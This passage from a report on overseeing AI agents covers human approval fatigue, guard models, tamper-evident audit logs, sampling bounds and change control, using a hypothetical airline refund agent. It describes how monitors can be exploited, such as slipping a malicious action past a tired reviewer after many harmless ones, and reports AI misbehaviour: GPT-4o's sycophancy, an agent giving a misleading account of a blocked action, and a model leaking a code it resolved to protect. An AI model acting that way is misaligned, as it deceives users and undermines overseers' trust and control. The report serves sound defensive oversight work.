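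Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode's guard blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

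Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop reading what they approve. But fatigue can't explain why testers missed about 83% early on. They may have trusted the agent too much, failed to understand the commands, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default for many subscribers, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

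People did better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of these. The approval requests described each action in plain language, which may have helped, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

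Both concern people who supervise an agent for their own use or in a test. An airline supervisor who reviews refunds as part of her job may be more careful than they are, or she may have a longer queue and less time for each request.

### When asking less often helps

If fatigue is the problem, fewer requests should leave more attention for each. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with a reviewer who works perfectly for the first C requests and then gets worse. After ℓ requests, the chance that the reviewer judges correctly is

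r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer is right half the time by the 50th request. Turan combined this reviewer with a guard that selected which of 125 actions to pass on. When the reviewer received every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer received only the riskiest 64%, that figure fell to 42%. It rose again when the guard passed on fewer actions, because the guard then missed too many dangerous ones.

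The result follows from the assumed fatigue and doesn't show how real people behave, but it does identify a weakness that an attacker could use. In the simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer caused so much fatigue that a malicious action placed after 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval. When the guard sent 26%, the chance was zero. Someone who wanted an improper refund from the airline could likewise ask for it after many ordinary requests.

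In Yan's experiment, giving people fewer actions to review didn't help them block more of those that went too far. For a second group, a model approved 8 of the harmless actions in advance, so people decided on only 10, including all 7 that went too far. They spent about 12 seconds on each decision, compared with 8 in the first group, but blocked slightly fewer of the 7 actions (53.9%). The difference may be chance, and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

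A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. People who decided on everything approved 40.3%, and those with the model's help approved 46.1%. Yan found that the third group blocked about 20 percentage points less than the first. Researchers assigned some of the third group's members separately rather than at random, so the size of the difference is less certain.

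Asking for approval less often is most likely to help when it removes routine requests and leaves questions that a person can answer. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejected plans surely reflect users' preferences rather than any danger, but the rejections show that people engage with plans. R1 already filters requests well, because only refunds above 500 dollars reach the supervisor. If the airline sent her every refund to be safe, she might make worse decisions on the large ones.

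### When the guard and the agent make the same mistake

A guard may run on the same model as the agent. In one of PolicyGuard's tests, GPT 5.4 reviewed its own pending actions using the guard's policy and checklist, and the share of tasks it completed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 50%. With a separate guard, also based on GPT 5.4, the share was 58%. The separate check therefore helped even with the same model, although the difference between 50% and 58% is four tasks.

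A guard model may misread a rule in the same way as the agent and so miss the resulting violations. Suppose an agent breaks R1 three times in 300 cases and the guard misses 8% of violations. If their errors are independent, about 0.24 violations get through on average. But if the agent broke R1 because it didn't count a voucher as a refund, and the guard makes the same mistake, all three get through.

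People and models can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the guard blocked, or 15%, but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed, or 5%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the guard's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the guard missed were apparently harder for people to catch as well, so adding the testers' refusals to the guard's would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943.

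Using a different model for the guard reduces the overlap between guard and agent only if its training was also different. The guard in AgentPolicyForge is a Qwen model, but it learned from labels written by Claude Sonnet 5, the same model as the agent it checked. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that such models may share biases. When they trained the guard on labels from a rule-checking program instead, it let through more violations (11.40%) but blocked slightly fewer harmless requests (6.54%).

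Asking a guard narrower questions also helps. In the same study, breaking an untrained guard's judgement into parts cut the rate of violations that got through from 24.49% to 16.07%, and the rate of harmless episodes wrongly blocked from 10.65% to 7.66%. For R3, the airline could ask whether a reply mentions the refund deadline and whether that deadline matches the fare table, rather than whether the reply is misleading. Code could do the fare table check.

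Cases that remain doubtful can go to a person. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, which limits how long an agent can keep looking for a way around the guard. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control to a person, who may change the details of the action. A supervisor who is given control could approve 400 of the 640 dollars.

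Escalation can catch a guard's mistake only if the guard reports low confidence in that decision. Yan separately tested a model that sorted tools by their consequences so that software could apply users' rules. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Sending low-confidence cases to the user cut this to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%, but the model had made the remaining mistakes with high confidence. To find such mistakes, the airline's staff would have to review a random sample of the actions that the guard allowed, with a record of its input and decision for each one.

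## What audit records can prove

An auditor who examines the $640 refund six months later can't observe the payment, and the model retains no record of the conversation. She has only the airline's records, so whether she can reach a verdict depends on what the airline stored at the time and who could have changed it since.

### The parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues write the verdict that an auditor needs as

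V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c the context in which it took place, ν the finding (complied or violated), r whoever or whatever was responsible, and σ the protection that makes the record trustworthy. Each part places its own condition on the log:

| Part | Condition | What the log needs for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | The customer, booking, amount and time |
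| c | Lifecycle coverage | Earlier attempts, denials, retries and requests for approval |
| ν | Policy checkability | Every fact that R1 depends on |
| r | Responsibility attribution | The chain from the customer through the agent and payment tool to the supervisor |
| σ | Evidence integrity | Protection against later changes |

A log can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. For example, a log that has an entry for every refund but omits the amounts covers every action, but nobody can use it to reconstruct any of them. Nian and colleagues therefore separately measure the share of actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary fields that each entry contains.

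The paper derives the five conditions from the form of the verdict but doesn't formally prove that they are sufficient. It also doesn't include a complete audit of a deployed system.

### A missing approval field

Suppose the log contains these two entries:

```
Entry A                          Entry B
action:    refund                action:    refund
customer:  C-2041                customer:  C-3307
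amount:    640                   amount:    640
approval:  AP-118, supervisor 14
gate:      allowed               gate:      allowed
```

If AP-118 is a valid approval for this refund, entry A complies with R1. The auditor can't tell whether entry B complies, because a supervisor may have approved the refund in a system that doesn't write to the log, or nobody may have approved it. An entry with `approval: none` would record a violation.

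Nian and colleagues state that, in general, a program can decide a rule only if the relevant log entries together supply every field the rule requires. If a required field appears in none of them, the verdict is ⊥ (undecidable). This follows directly from the definition, and they concede that it isn't a deep result, but it means that no number of additional entries like B would help the auditor.

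The word "allowed" in entry B is somewhat reassuring, since a correct gate would have stopped an unapproved payment. But if the auditor relied on this, she would be trusting the gate she is supposed to check. She would also need to know which version of the policy the gate enforced that day, because someone may have raised the limit to 1,000 dollars for a week.

Nobody can recover a log field that left no trace. For cases where logs are missing, Nian and colleagues describe a technique that hides a statistical signal in text as a model writes it, so that an auditor can later work out which of several agents wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, the technique attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. It can't show whether a supervisor approved a payment.

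The five conditions apply only to rules that a program can check, which largely excludes R3. For R3, the log can only preserve the agent's reply, the customer's question and the fare rules in force that day, so that a person can judge the reply.

### What to store for each action

Many companies store the customer's message and the agent's reply. An opinion piece from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, calls this a transcript rather than an audit trail. In its example, an employee with no right to executive pay data asks an internal assistant about it and gets a correct answer. The transcript doesn't show which data the assistant retrieved, whether the employee had permission, or whether a check ran.

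In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose a fuller record. For each action, their software stores the call the model proposed, the policy check and policy version, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also stores the sources the agent had read, the software versions in use and any other agent that delegated the task.

Separate fields for the proposal and the execution would let the airline show that the agent proposed 640 dollars and the supervisor reduced it to 400. The approval field should include the text she saw when she decided. It should also include a digital signature that ties her to this action, because any program with access to the log could write "approved by supervisor 14".

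Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A query on the matching field returned only that entry. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, since the alternative was a plain text log rather than a mature audit product.

An audit can produce wrong results when records reuse identifiers. For *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues wrote a program to find rule violations in 300 stored runs from τ-bench. It matched each tool call to its result by an identifier, but most runs used the same identifier more than once, so the program paired some calls with unrelated results. After the team corrected this, the count of runs with charges or refunds above 100 dollars rose from 64 to 79.

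### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the text changes the value, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same value. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries, with made-up and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
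|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent requests a refund of 640 dollars | none | 3f9a |
| 2 | Supervisor 14 refuses | 3f9a | b210 |
| 3 | Payment system pays 640 dollars | b210 | 77ce |

Suppose someone at the airline later changes "refuses" to "approves" in entry 2. The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 05d4. Entry 3 still contains b210, so an auditor who recalculates the hashes finds the mismatch.

Whoever altered the log can repair the chain by putting 05d4 into entry 3. This changes entry 3's hash, so each later entry has to be updated in turn, which a computer can do for a whole log in moments. The chain therefore exposes a careless change, but not one made by someone who can rewrite every later entry.

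Digital signatures make logs harder to rewrite. The logging software signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. An intruder without the private key can't produce valid signatures for altered entries. Nian and colleagues place signed records at the top of their four-level scale, above hash chains, append-only logs and unprotected logs. But if the airline holds the private key, it can sign a rewritten log, so the signatures give little protection in a dispute with the airline.

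Removing the last entry is even simpler. Without entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, and the record of the payment is gone. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested an edit and a deletion at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain detected all of them except the two at the final entry.

They closed this gap by sealing the log after every 100 entries. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, called the root, represents the whole group. With these seals, the system detected all the edits and deletions. To verify one entry against the root, an auditor needs only about seven other hashes and doesn't have to see the other 99 entries.

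### Copies outside the airline

The seals don't help if the airline keeps two complete logs, one for itself and one for auditors. Each log is consistent, and Bindschaedler and colleagues found that no internal check could expose the second one. An auditor needs something the airline can't change. If she had received the value 77ce on the evening of the refund, she would notice any later change to the three entries.

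The airline can deposit such values in several places:

| Where the value goes | What the auditor must trust | What the parties must agree on beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A signed summary | The signing key | Whose key counts |
| A public transparency log | The log's operator | Which log to use |
| A timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use |
| A public blockchain | That the chain remains available | Nothing |

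For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it sufficient to keep a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten. They recommend a blockchain for disputes between organisations that never chose a neutral third party. From measured usage, they estimate that depositing one root per 100 entries would cost 2.30 dollars for 100,000 entries on a low-cost network and 6,885 dollars on Ethereum's main network. A timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

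A deposited value proves that the log entries existed by the time of the deposit. Until then, the airline can rewrite them. If it logs one event per second and makes a deposit every 100 events, it has less than two minutes to do so. Making the deposits a week late gives it another week, so someone outside the airline should check that they arrive on schedule. If the airline signs its old logs only after a complaint, the signature doesn't prove that the logs went unaltered in the months before.

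The outside copy is also only a hash, so if the airline loses the entry, the auditor can confirm that a record existed but can't read it.

### Missing and false entries

None of these techniques shows that the airline logged everything. If an employee issues a refund directly through the bank's website, the agent's log has no entry for it and the chain remains intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system.

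The auditor needs a second source to find such gaps. *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed permissions and audit logs, includes a plan to compare the calls that reach the tools with the log entries while testers deliberately restart parts of the system. The target is an entry for every call. The airline can do something similar with its bank statement, where every refund should match a log entry.

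Proving compliance with R2 and R5 depends heavily on having complete records. To show that no customer record left the company, the airline needs records of every channel through which one could have left. For R5, the auditor has to start from an independent list of complaints, such as one from the mail server, because a complaint that never entered the log can't appear there as overdue.

An entry can also be false when it is written, and the chain then preserves the false statement. The entry for an identity check should therefore come from the identity system rather than the agent. If an attacker takes full control of the machine running the logging software, nobody can trust the entries written afterwards, though earlier ones remain protected if an outside copy exists.

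### The cost of recording

Delay is a poor reason not to keep such records. Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, a gate that members of the same group developed. It checks each tool call and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and 95% were below 14.7 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

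The accompanying test used 48 attacks that the researchers selected, such as planted instructions and attempts to send data outside. Aegis blocked all 48, but it also interfered with six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The test measured blocking and speed, not whether an auditor could reach correct verdicts from the records.

Most of the 8.3 milliseconds probably goes to the network request and the checks, because recording alone is much faster. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder took a median of 0.05 milliseconds per event. It stored 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log.

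### What a clean sample shows

With good records, the airline can check R1 completely, because a program can compare every payment with the approvals. To check R3, a person has to read each chat, and an airline with 100,000 chats a year can afford to pay staff to read only some of them.

Suppose staff draw 300 chats at random and find no faulty answer about fares. If p is the share of all chats with a faulty answer and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For a sample of n cases:

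(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 300 chats, the bound is about 1%. The agent might be giving no faulty answers or 1,000 a year, and in the second case one sample in twenty would still contain none. If staff found one faulty answer in the 300, the bound would rise to about 1.6%.

The calculation requires a random sample. Chats that led to a complaint would make the agent look worse than it is, while chats chosen by its developers might make it look better. The calculation can't be applied to the 48 attacks that Aegis blocked, because the researchers picked them. Even if those attacks had been drawn at random, the true miss rate could still be 6%.

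The result is weaker if the cases are not independent. If the 300 chats fall into 30 groups of ten nearly identical questions, and the agent gets each group all right or all wrong, the airline has effectively tested 30 cases, and the bound is about 10%.

A good average can also hide a high error rate for a small group. If only six of the 300 customers asked about bereavement fares, six correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 39% on such questions. The airline would need a separate, larger sample of those chats to estimate the rate more precisely.

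### Models that review stored runs

The airline could have a model read many more conversations than its staff can. When a rule changes, the model could also check how often past conversations would have broken the new one. But processing a long conversation takes a lot of compute, and the model would have to reread it for every new rule.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested a method that uses less compute. A writer model reads each stored run once and produces a ledger, a short account of the agent's actions with their recipients, amounts and results. The writer isn't given any rules. Later, a reader model checks each new rule against the ledger alone. The team used 900 runs from three benchmarks and a small open model with 12 billion parameters for both roles.

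The small reader was significantly more accurate with ledgers than with full runs on four of the eight sets of rules in the comparison, and the difference wasn't significant on the other four. Checking eight rules took about 50,000 tokens per run with a ledger, including the tokens used to write it, and 240,000 without one. Checking a single rule took slightly more tokens with a ledger than without one.

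Its error rates were still considerable. The team set the threshold for each rule on half of the runs, with the aim of wrongly flagging at most 10% of the compliant ones, and then tested it on the other half. For one of the benchmarks, the results were:

| Reviewer | Rules about one action: violations caught | Compliant runs flagged | Rules that combine facts: violations caught | Compliant runs flagged |
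|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, ledger | 77.8% | 1.3% | 59.9% | 4.9% |
| Small model, full run | 53.7% | 2.7% | 5.8% | 1.6% |
| Larger model, full run | 83.5% | 1.5% | 45.1% | 3.0% |

One of the combined rules, which resembles R2, prohibits emails to any recipient whose address doesn't appear in the user's messages. Judged by the models' own verdicts, without a tuned threshold, the small model missed 20 of 93 violations when given ledgers. Given full runs, it missed only 6 but also flagged 198 of the 207 compliant runs. The larger model, with 31 billion parameters, missed 69. More capable models may do better, but the airline would have to test this on its own cases.

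The upper bound from sampling also rises when a reviewer misses violations. Suppose a model reviews 300 random runs and catches 60% of violations, staff dismiss its false alarms, and no confirmed violations remain. The equation becomes (1 − 0.6p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, and the upper bound on the violation rate p rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

Nagarajan and colleagues could calculate these rates because scripts had determined the correct answers from the tool results. For rules of this kind, an airline with equally good logs could run such a script instead of the model. It would need a model's judgement mainly for rules like R3, which depend on what a message means. On two such rules, the small model did better with full runs than with ledgers.

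Ledgers also failed when they omitted who had acted. In one benchmark, customers could change settings on their own phones. The reader marked the agent at fault in 12 of 14 compliant runs where the ledger recorded that roaming had been switched on but not that the customer had done it. The team advises organisations to keep the original runs, because any later check that relies on the ledger will miss whatever it left out, and to have a person read the original run before any serious decision.

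### Evidence of behaviour and evidence of process

All the checks so far look at what the agent did. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan calls this behavioural evidence and distinguishes it from process evidence, which concerns the steps a company takes to make its models behave as intended. He writes about developers and their published descriptions of intended behaviour, but suggests that operators could also provide both kinds. For the airline, a sample of chats is behavioural evidence, and a record that staff tested each prompt edit before release is process evidence.

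Observed behaviour and process records can each partly fill the other's gaps. Some violations are hard to notice, since a customer who received an incomplete fare condition may never find out. When a violation is discovered, observers often can't tell whether it was an isolated mistake or part of a pattern. Process records may help them decide, but a company may not follow the process it describes, or may describe the wrong one. Chan gives the example of xAI's August 2025 risk framework, which included no measures against unauthorised changes to the system prompt, although such a change had led the company's chatbot Grok to make antisemitic comments a month earlier.

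Chan points out that outsiders may learn nothing from a compliance score such as "95% adherence", or from the difference between 95% and 98%. A company may score low because a rule is difficult rather than because it made too little effort, and two companies may test the same rule differently. Pressure to publish good scores could also lead a company to make its rules vaguer. For example, the airline could raise its score on R3 by no longer requiring answers to be complete.

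Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) argue in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* that regulators who rely on the system prompt would certify a company's intentions instead of its system's performance. The prompt is attractive as process evidence because anyone can read it, but the effect of an instruction depends on the model, the task and the surrounding text. In IH-Benchmark, for example, identical warnings had uneven results.

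They add that people understand "be truthful" through shared social conventions, while a model responds to patterns it learned in training. A company could also publish a reassuring prompt but shape the model's behaviour by other means, such as further training.

The system prompt still matters as evidence because edits to it have quickly changed chatbots' behaviour. A regulator investigating an incident therefore needs to know what the prompt contained at the time. Neumann and colleagues want companies to document each version, the reasons for each change, who approved it and test results showing its effects.

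Software can establish which prompt and model were in use. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) compares the running model and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions before an agent handles a request. In simulations, this check stopped every attempt to use a substituted model or an altered prompt. Without it, no model substitution was detected, because the substitute completed the task and its behaviour didn't reveal which model was running. The released software relies on a report from the machine that runs the agent, so it can't detect a false report from a compromised machine. An approved model with an approved prompt can also still give a wrong answer about fares.

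### The agent's own explanation

If the auditor asked the agent why it paid the refund, it would probably give a fluent answer, but the model would be generating new text from whatever the harness supplied. It would have no access to the computation that led to the payment, or to any relevant messages that a summary had dropped.

One of Nguyen and Husain's published runs shows how misleading an agent's account of its own actions can be. An agent at one organisation asked an agent at another to mark a student as graduated in the second organisation's records. The second agent tried to save the change, but a gate blocked it because the request came from outside. The agent then replied that it lacked the authority to change "data from other organizations". Someone who read only this reply would wrongly conclude that the agent had declined to act and that the records belonged to another organisation.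 This is a single run with GPT-4o-mini, an older and small model, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts may be more useful, because it can influence the action. But it doesn't prove compliance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gave away an access code after resolving in its reasoning to protect it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their record because its form varies between models and versions, it may contain private or proprietary information, and providers may prohibit customers from storing it. These objections are practical, and the reasoning could still help an investigator. Where its contract allows, the airline could keep the reasoning as a source of leads and use the payment and approval records to reach a verdict on R1.

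### Customer data in the logs

A log that lets an auditor reconstruct every conversation also contains names, bookings, complaints and perhaps passport numbers. It is another copy of the data that R2 protects, and anyone who steals it gets all of that data at once. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR require companies to limit the personal data they collect and keep. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't establish which privacy techniques would preserve enough detail for an audit. Ledgers have the same problem because they also contain names and amounts.

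Nguyen and Husain store only a hash of each tool call's details. An auditor can confirm that a document matches the log, but can't read the amount of a refund from the log. Unless the airline also keeps the original details elsewhere, the auditor can't determine whether R1 was met. Hashes also protect predictable data poorly, because someone who knows everything about a refund except the amount can hash the details with each plausible amount until one matches.

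Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the details instead, in a way that lets the airline disclose single entries:

1. The software derives a key for each group of entries from one master key.
2. From the group's key, it derives a separate key for each entry.
3. It encrypts the details with the entry's key and puts only their hash into the chain.
4. In an audit, the airline hands over the keys for the entries in question. The auditor decrypts them and checks that the details match the hashes.

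An auditor who investigates three refunds out of a thousand can then read only those three. But if a court orders the airline to hand over a group's key, every entry in that group becomes readable. The auditor should also select the entries, because a sample that the airline chose would not support the 3/n calculation.

Encryption also helps when a customer asks the airline to erase her data. Deleting her entry would break the chain, but the airline can destroy the key to her entry and leave the hash in place. It also has to destroy every key from which it could derive hers, so it must first store the keys for other customers' entries separately. The time of the action and the name of the tool remain readable. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR, because that depends on the jurisdiction, how long the airline keeps the data, and whether someone could link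 what remains to the customer.

The airline can reduce the conflict by keeping different fields for different periods, within legal limits. For R1, it needs the amounts, dates, approvals and a code that links refunds to the same customer, so it could delete the chat after a few months and an auditor could still check the payment. R3 depends on the exact words of the reply, so once the airline deletes the chat, nobody can determine from its records whether the agent told the customer the truth about her fare.

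## Keeping behaviour constant when prompts and models change

Over two years, the airline's staff will edit the prompt, the developer will replace the model and update the software that runs it, and engineers will rework the tools. Any of these changes can make an agent break a rule it has followed for months, and the company that made the change often finds out from its users.

### What can change under a running service

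| Part | Who can change it | How a rule can suffer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The airline's staff, and the developer if it adds instructions of its own | A shorter version omits a fare condition that R3 needs |
| Model | The airline, by requesting another one, or the developer, by updating the model behind the same name | The new model is keener to please and promises refunds |
| Serving software | The developer or the cloud company that runs the model | The same model gives worse answers |
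| Tools | The airline's engineers and suppliers | A tool starts to report amounts in a different unit |

A change to a tool can cause even a gate to fail. Suppose the payment system reports refunds in cents, so the gate's limit for R1 is set at 50,000, or 500 dollars. If the supplier switches to reporting in dollars, a refund of 640 dollars reaches the gate as 640 and passes without approval.

The developer can also change many things that an operator never sees. FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning*, part of a governance framework for the finance industry, lists hidden system prompts, hardware, default settings and quantisation (storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory). *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) counts 48 techniques for adapting an existing model. Some, such as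 editing individual facts a model has learned, can change its behaviour substantially with almost no computing power.

### An edit that bypassed review

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about other subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI wrote that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The edit bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes.

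Users noticed the odd replies, and the problem ended after a few hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. It also promised further checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a round-the-clock monitoring team. It didn't explain how the person had got access. The company had already blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) reports.

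Publishing a prompt helps outsiders only if the published text matches the one in use. After Grok posted antisemitic comments in July, xAI blamed a prompt that included a sentence missing from the published history. Willison pointed out that xAI was updating the public copy by hand.

Staff may not follow a review process that they can skip, just as a model may not follow a rule in its system prompt. The airline can instead give write access to the live prompt only to its release software, which installs a new version only after a second person has approved it.

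### An update that test users liked

A model can change considerably while its name stays the same. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the first year after its launch there, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). The update of 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

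OpenAI monitored early use for two days. By Sunday, 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. The company edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the update for about five days.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may together have caused the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

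Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version while the rest kept the old one. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update anyway. It then began adding a sycophancy test and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the measurements look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates.

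An airline that judged a new model by customer satisfaction could make the same mistake. Customers will probably rate the agent highly if it gives them refunds they aren't entitled to, so its ratings might rise as its compliance with R1 falls.

### Faults in the software around Claude

Anthropic has published two accounts of periods when Claude's answers got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software and servers that run Anthropic's models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to Anthropic's coding agent and two related products.

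| Change | Began | Ended | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer contexts | 5 August 2025 | 4 to 18 September | Worse answers |
| A faulty setting disturbed the choice of words | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| New code triggered a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips | Late August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | Poor word choices, because the best candidate sometimes dropped out |
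| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Less intelligent answers |
| Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| A new line in the prompt limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Poorer code |

In 2025, a routing fault initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

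Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic had trouble telling these reports from normal variation in feedback and did not investigate until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic later developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

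In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for an error that sometimes removed the most probable next word. In August 2025, they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault in the compiler. The airline should therefore keep a test in its harness for every workaround and rerun it when somebody removes the workaround.

In 2026 users again reported the problem first, and Anthropic's tests didn't initially reproduce their complaints. The new prompt line instructed Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic has since committed to running a broad set of tests on each model for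 every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to introducing risky changes gradually.

The 2026 changes didn't affect the API, which operators use to call the model from their own software. They would not have affected an airline with its own harness, but they might have affected one that had built its agent on Anthropic's ready-made Agent SDK.

Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, also found signs of the decline when she analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions. The agent had shifted from researching first towards editing first, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic's report doesn't confirm all her claims, but it describes closely matching symptoms. The airline could use its audit log in the same way. If the gate suddenly holds back more refunds, or the agent looks up fares less often, the agent's behaviour may have changed even though nobody at the airline changed anything.

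### Releasing a change step by step

The airline can guard against such failures by handling every change in a fixed order:

1. It requests the model by the name of a fixed snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, so that it gets a new version only when it asks for one.
2. It stores the prompt with its code, along with the snapshot name, the tool definitions, the gate's rules and the settings of any guard or summarising model. Each combination gets a version number, which the audit log records with every action.
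3. Someone other than the author approves the change. Some changes also have legal consequences, for instance if EU law counts them as a "substantial modification".
4. The release software runs a regression test, which is a fixed set of cases with known correct outcomes, on both the old and the new version.
5. If the results are good enough, a small share of customers, say 5%, gets the new version.
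6. Staff compare these customers' conversations with those of customers who still have the old version. They use the same days for both, because a storm changes what people ask.
7. If compliance falls, the software switches everyone back to the old version.

The regression test should cover every rule and include cases where the agent should say yes. It should also include past failures from the audit log, long conversations, and conversations that the harness has compacted.

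Staff can't reliably test a new version by replaying an old conversation, because the customer's recorded replies may no longer fit once the agent answers differently. Instead, a second model can play the customer, as in τ²-Bench, or the test can start from a saved conversation and judge only the agent's next step.

Rolling back also takes preparation. The airline has to keep the old prompt, tools and settings in working order and decide what happens to conversations that began under the new version. It can't undo refunds it has already paid. If the developer has withdrawn the old snapshot, the airline can't return to it.

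### What a snapshot name guarantees

A provider that offers a snapshot of a model indicates that the model behind that name will stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that users have no practical way to verify this.

A provider may change the software around a trained model without altering the model itself. The Claude faults of 2025 occurred under unchanged model names. Answers also vary from one call to the next, and FINOS warns that this variation remains a risk even with a fixed version.

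The airline does gain control over when it adopts a new model. It can test the successor first, whereas ChatGPT's users simply received the April update. The contract determines whether the provider must announce changes to its serving software.

### New failures behind an equal average

Suppose the old and the new version each pass 97% of 1,000 test cases. They may have failed on the same 30 cases, or the new version may have fixed all 30 and failed on 30 others. If b cases go from right to wrong and c cases go from wrong to right, then for n cases

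change in accuracy = (c − b) / n

share of correct cases lost = b / (number of cases the old version got right)

When b and c are equal, accuracy doesn't change, however large both numbers are. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured the share of correct cases lost for updates of small open models. Some of their results were:

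| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 points | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |
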